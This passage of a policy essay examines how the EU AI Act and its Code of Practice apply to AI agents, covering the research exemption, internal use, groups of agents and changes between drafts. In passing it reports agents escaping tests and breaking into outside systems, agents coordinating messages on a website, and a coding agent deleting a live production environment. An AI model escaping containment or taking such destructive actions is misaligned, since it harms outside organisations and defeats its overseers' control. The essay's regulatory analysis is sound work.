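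The exemption might also fail because the Commission treats a provider's further training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a developer released a model in March and tested a further-trained version in July. The test came before the new version's release but after the developer placed the model on the market, so on this view Article 2(8) wouldn't apply. According to Euronews, both incidents occurred before the models went on the EU market, but it matters whether that refers to new models or to new versions of old ones, which the AI Office can ask about.

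Either argument gives the office a sound reason to request information. So does the fact that both companies have other models on the EU market, because those models may well share security systems and risk procedures with the ones that escaped. A weakness in those procedures would be relevant to products already on sale. Scannell's reading may therefore protect the companies from a fine for the escape without entitling them to refuse questions about it.

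The companies could also object to a fine because both break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when fines became possible. The Commission would have an easier case if it could show that the same shortcomings continued after that date. For these reasons, a case about risk management is more likely to hold up in court than one about the break-ins alone.

Even if these duties reach agents still being tested, the Commission has no express power to stop a company from running an internal test. Its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns supply on the market. It could, however, ask for measures to reduce the risk once an evaluation had raised serious concern.

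Other laws still apply to a test that goes wrong. Article 2(8) requires this for EU law. In California, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### Agents that companies use only internally

AI developers often use a model internally before selling it, for example by having agents write the company's software. An agent that fixes bugs for the company's engineers every day is in use rather than in testing, even if the company is still learning how well it performs. But if the agent helps to build the next model, the developer might call the work "development", and it will often be hard to distinguish use from development.

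Where the agent is used also matters. If the developer's staff in Dublin use it, the company is arguably putting a system into service for its own use in the EU. The frontier model inside the agent then also counts as placed on the market, even though the use is purely internal. If only staff in California use the agent, the company has not placed anything on the EU market or put anything into service in the EU.

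| What the company does | If everything before release is exempt | If the duties cover the whole lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests an unreleased frontier model in a sandbox | No duties under the Act | Must assess and contain systemic risks |
| Has an agent on that model write code for staff in California | Probably no duties | Must do the same, at least if it later sells the model in the EU |
| Gives the same agent to staff in Dublin | Model duties probably apply | Model duties apply |
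| Builds an agent on a model already on sale, to pay its own suppliers | System rules apply once the agent goes live | The same |

The Commission official's position falls between the two columns. The Act would apply to an internal agent only once it escaped and affected the EU market. That would give companies a reason to contain their agents well, but they would learn that the Act applied only after an accident. It would also do little to prevent accidents, because the AI Office couldn't require better containment in advance.

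If Scannell is right, a developer in California could use its strongest model internally for months to run thousands of agents and have no EU duties for that model until release. The summer's incidents are a strong argument against that result, since unreleased agents harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. The counterargument is that lawmakers excluded research on purpose. Developers run many experiments that never become products, and justifying each one to a regulator in Brussels would slow harmless work as well as dangerous work.

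Scannell also says that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests. That is a reason to amend the Act, for instance by applying the security duties to frontier models from the start of training, rather than to stretch the meaning of "placing on the market". The Commission doesn't seem to want an amendment for now. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate to deal with rogue agents.

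Most agent builders can ignore this dispute. Article 2(8) exempts the invoice firm's tests of its agent with a mock bank. Once the agent pays real suppliers, the firm has put a system into service for its own use, even if it never sells the agent and calls the first month a pilot. The model provider's duties are the same at either stage, because the model was already on the market when the firm bought access.

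## Does the Code cover agents well enough?

The Code of Practice deals fairly well with a single agent running on a frontier model. It gives providers little help with groups of agents, and it doesn't clearly require them to ask builders what they have made. Several prominent criticisms of the Code are about the AI Act or its technical standards, so improving the Code wouldn't resolve them.

One of these came from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, whose report *Ahead of the Curve* appeared shortly before the final Code. In *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, Werner (2025) described it as a call for the EU to clarify how the Act applies to agents, but credited it to a different think tank. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk presenting the report, Staes-Polet said that the Act places requirements on both the model and the agent,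 and that model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the expertise and resources.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a harsher prediction from The Future Society's report, that the standards then being drafted for high-risk systems (such as an agent that screens job applicants) would probably leave some of the risks from agents uncovered. The prediction may well be right, but it isn't a criticism of the Code, which the experts hadn't finished when The Future Society wrote the report.

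The European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, followed with a brief in October 2025. *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents can evolve unpredictably, interact with one another and operate beyond meaningful human control, and that the Act "only partially addresses" the resulting systemic risks. The brief calls the Act a strong foundation but recommends ways to make oversight continuous and dynamic, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025).

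The Code already partly does this for frontier models. A signatory must run lighter tests during development, monitor the model for as long as it is on the market, and normally update its report on its most capable models every six months. The ACM's point is stronger for agents built on smaller models, whose providers have none of these duties.

### One mention of "AI agents"

The final Safety and Security Chapter uses the words "AI agents" once, in an example of a safety mitigation. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren presents the Code as covering agents more fully than this single mention suggests. Nugteren describes collusion and mis-coordination between models as tendencies "requiring evaluation", and says the Code requires techniques for safe ecosystems of agents.

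The brief is about half right, because some lists in the Chapter set a minimum and others only give examples. The Chapter's glossary says that "including", in any of its forms, introduces the minimum that a term requires. The list of tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk uses "include", so signatories have agreed to consider collusion, which is on the list, though they have to test for it only if it matters to a risk they are assessing. The list of mitigations begins with "Examples", so signatories don't have to build the communication protocols for agents that it mentions.

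*AI Agents Under EU Law* defends the lack of a legal definition of agents as a deliberate choice. Lawmakers defined AI systems by their functions so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the definition whenever engineers found a new way to build one. This works for a single agent. The Chapter describes the invoice agent well enough without using the word "agent", because it covers autonomous operation, tool use, long-term planning and the level of human oversight. A definition would also start arguments about whether a chatbot that runs one web search counts as an agent.

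However, neutrality is a weaker defence of the Code than of the Act. The Act can be general because the Code is supposed to supply the detail, and drafters can revise a code more easily than a regulation. The useful test of the Code is therefore whether it gives providers a procedure for each risk that agents pose.

### Groups of agents

The Code does not adequately cover risks that arise between agents, such as when agents cause harm together although no single output is harmful. Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, writing for Tech Policy Press, find that the Code acknowledges such risks but gives no guidance on how to mitigate them or whether model providers bear any responsibility for them.

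Older software has also caused such harm. Nugteren's brief cites US regulators' findings on the events of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive share prices down sharply and back up within minutes. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on the German website for weeks, which suggests that language models can also produce unplanned group behaviour.

The Code addresses agents best in its rules on testing, which require a signatory's tests to match the model's expected use, for instance by using equivalent scaffolding. If builders commonly run the model as a team of agents, testing one agent alone doesn't match that use. A provider that knows its model is used in four-agent invoice systems should therefore test it in a similar system.

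This covers teams that one builder has assembled. It works less well when strangers' agents meet, as when the invoice firm's agent negotiates a late-payment fee with a supplier's agent that runs on another company's model. Suppose builders commonly use ten models, each with three scaffolds. That makes 30 different agents and

30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs

before anyone considers larger groups. No provider will test them all, and the Code offers no way to choose.

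Providers have some responsibility for risks from interactions between models, though Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt this. The Chapter lists interactions with other AI models and systems as a source of systemic risk, and a signatory that finds such a risk unacceptable has to reduce it like any other. But each signatory assesses the risks "stemming from the model", meaning its own. When two companies' models cause harm together, each company can say that the risk stems from the other's model, and the Code has no rule for deciding which company is responsible or for making them test their models together.

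### Builders outside the high-risk tier

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. Tech Policy Press opens with this incident in arguing that the Act isn't ready for agents. Writing and deploying software is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act. Hacker and Holweg's example of an agent that installs security updates worldwide also falls outside the high-risk category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says a coding agent triggers the Act's transparency rules and, if its code ends up in connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act.

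This is a fair criticism of the Act, but the drafters of the Code could not have fixed the problem. The Code gives model providers a way to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and neither article binds someone who only builds a system.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended this focus on models when the third draft came out. Marcus compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards rather than certifying each vehicle built with them. Checking a model once does take less work than checking thousands of products. But the comparison also supports the critics, because the EU requires approval for each type of car. Testing a model well doesn't make up for giving an agent a payment tool without a limit, just as a sound engine doesn't make up for bad brakes.

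Other laws fill part of the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies eight EU instruments besides the AI Act that can apply to an agent, depending on what it does. The invoice agent, already subject to data-protection law, would also come under financial-services law if it began giving investment advice. So a builder with few duties under the AI Act can still need legal advice. The paper's twelve steps for working out which laws apply are a lot of work for a firm that only wants an agent to pay its bills.

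The same paper finds nearly the opposite problem in the high-risk tier, where an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and after six months it ranks applicants quite differently. The builder would have to show whether this was adaptation it had planned for or a substantial modification of the system, and it couldn't do so without a record of how the notes changed the rankings. From December 2027, a builder that moves from invoices to recruitment may therefore go from almost no duties to some it can't meet with its present design. The Code doesn't help with this, because its monitoring rules concern systemic risk and the drift happens in the builder's own memory store.

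### Thin guidance and a tender

*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes while a system runs. Work on standards had also not kept up with developments. Security researchers had produced detailed classifications of attacks on agents too late for the drafting cycle of the cybersecurity standard.

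The guidance has improved a little since then. The Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 explain what an agent must disclose to the people it deals with, and the draft guidance on high-risk systems is relevant to agents that a company markets for almost any task. Both documents concern finished systems, and neither explains how a signatory should test or monitor a model that others will put into agents.

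In its help-desk answer on agents, the European Commission points to other work, an AI Office call for bids to provide technical assistance on AI safety. One lot (a part of the contract that bidders can win separately) is for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The outcome of that lot is unconfirmed, as is whether the AI Office has received any work under it.

The tender is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Commission has ignored agents, but it does little to address the complaint that guidance is thin. A contractor's tests would help the AI Office examine models without giving providers or builders any guidance. The tests would help more if the office published the methods, because signatories must keep up with the state of the art and would find it hard to ignore tests that the regulator uses.

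### Does the Code ask too much?

Meta, which rejected the Code, objected instead that it went far beyond the Act, and xAI, which signed only part of it, said the other chapters overreached. As reported, neither objection was about agents, and xAI signed the chapter containing nearly all the provisions on autonomy and tools. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the March 2025 draft "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". It argued that they would use up limited resources for managing risk without clear benefit.

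The Code contains measures that Article 55 doesn't mention, such as outside evaluators and reporting deadlines counted in days. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a company that dislikes these measures can decline to sign and show its compliance in another way, as Meta must. An authority also needs a standard for judging whether a provider has done enough, and Article 55's "without undue delay" is a vague one.

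Vagueness is a better complaint, and companies and their critics could share it. Signatories must do many things that are "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That definition gives the provider of an agent model very little help in deciding how many simulated bank accounts to build. Much of the vagueness comes from the flexibility that industry wanted. The drafters had tried to be more exact, and the second draft measured the effort spent bringing out a model's abilities partly in engineering hours. The chairs dropped this measure because it didn't suit many providers' size and structure and wouldn't have been sufficient anyway. They removed other numerical indicators because companies could game them.

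The chairs wanted the safety duties to apply to few companies. In the statement accompanying the European Commission's text of the Chapter, they based their assumption of about 5 to 15 providers on the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They expected the compute threshold to capture hundreds of models within a few years, most of them no longer advanced. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and to state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), also described the safety section as relevant to a small number of providers.

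There is also a practical reason for this. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which would be nearly seven people per provider if there were 15 providers, but only one if there were 100. One person could hardly read a provider's Model Reports, let alone rerun an agent test.

A narrow scope gives less protection to people who deal with agents built on models just below the frontier. Good scaffolding can make up much of the difference between two models, and a cheaper model appeals to anyone who wants to run thousands of agents. A narrow scope is therefore easier to defend if the Commission is willing to use its power to designate smaller models based on their autonomy and tool use.

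### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the chairs presented in March, was considerably longer than the final version from July. The draft listed 35 sources of systemic risk, and the final version lists 37. Neither of the two added entries concerns agents. One covers capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and the other comes from splitting the entry on misalignment in two. The entries on collusion, mis-coordination and interactions with other AI systems hardly changed.

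| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inability to oversee and control "autonomous" models, with possible large-scale threats | Losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Scaffolding in tests | Take account of foreseeable integrations; using the same scaffolding is an example for the provider's own products | At least match the expected use, judged by planned integrations and known uses of similar models |
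| New tools after release | A change in "affordances" can require a new report | "Access to additional tools" is a named example |
| Internet access during development | A named example of a point at which to reassess risk | Points for lighter tests may depend on "affordances" |
| Safe groups of agents | Examples include a reputation system | Model identification replaces the reputation system |
| Monitoring methods | Examples include new ways to monitor AI agents | Privacy-preserving logging, with no mention of agents |

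The final text is mostly better on tools. The rule on similar models gives a provider less room to claim that it didn't expect its model to end up in a bank's payment system. The definition of loss of control is also clearer, since a provider can no longer begin by arguing about whether its model is autonomous. But removing the example of internet access weakened the text. The models involved in the summer's break-ins reached outside systems during tests, and a rule that specifically mentioned the moment of connecting a model to a network would have been harder to overlook.

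The most important cut was to providers' duty to gather information from builders. The second draft would have made providers collect it through their licences. The third would have required them to use best efforts to obtain it from licensees, builders or users, particularly where their other monitoring was insufficient. In the final text, signatories only recognise the importance of cooperating with builders and record what they know about how others integrate the model. Under the third draft, the provider might have sent the invoice firm a short questionnaire asking whether its agent could pay without approval, but under the final Code it can guess from the firm's traffic instead.

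The drafters also cut the measure that dealt most directly with interacting systems. It would have required larger signatories to share evaluation tools and good practice, where necessary, with companies whose models or systems theirs might foreseeably interact with. The stated reason for the measure was that a malfunction in one system could set off a chain reaction in others. A recital in the final Chapter mentions the advantages of sharing, and the Chapter lists tools for other actors as a possible mitigation. The drafters also removed the third draft's request that signatories consider telling the AI Office about significant internal use of models they didn't intend to sell in the EU.

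### How the Code could catch up

In their plan for the third draft, the chairs wrote that additional measures might become necessary for "certain models used in agentic AI systems". In an appendix, they recommended reviewing the safety rules every two years, with a faster route for emergencies that threatened large-scale, irreversible harm. The final Chapter contains neither passage. The chairs repeated the recommendation about reviews in a separate statement, which doesn't bind the Commission.

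Two years from publication is July 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has begun a review, and the July 2025 text still applies in early December 2026. Agents have changed a great deal in that time, and the reply that the Code can be updated depends on a revision that has not yet happened.

According to the third draft, signatories would need to sign any updated version of the Code, and a company that had just lost control of its agents in a test might be reluctant to accept stricter rules about them. Guidance from the AI Office would be quicker. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the Chapter in accordance with such guidance and in light of the Chapter's purpose. Reading it in light of its purpose already prevents a provider from ignoring agents on the grounds that the Code barely mentions them, but doesn't establish which groups of agents to test. The AI Office could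 specify those groups in its guidance.

The chairs also worried that the office might not notice when guidance was needed. Its staff were capable, but there were few of them and they constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI and consider what they meant for the office's work. The chairs proposed a small technical unit to do this.

### Which criticisms hold

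The text supports the criticism about groups of agents, but I think the loss of the duty to ask builders matters more. A provider can't choose sensibly among 435 pairs of agents if it doesn't know which ones its customers run, and a purposive reading can't give it that knowledge. The complaint about thin guidance also holds for the model rules, although the Commission has given more guidance on finished systems. The complaint that the Code hardly mentions agents is accurate but matters much less, because the provisions on tools and autonomy already cover a single agent.

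The provisions on agents give little support to the companies' claim of overreach. The final text requires less than the draft did in most of the places where compliance would have taken providers effort. Both of the main gaps could be closed without a new law. The AI Office could restore the best-efforts duty in the next version of the Code. Until then, it could issue guidance that signatories should test the group arrangements they know to be common and state in the Model Report which ones they did not test.
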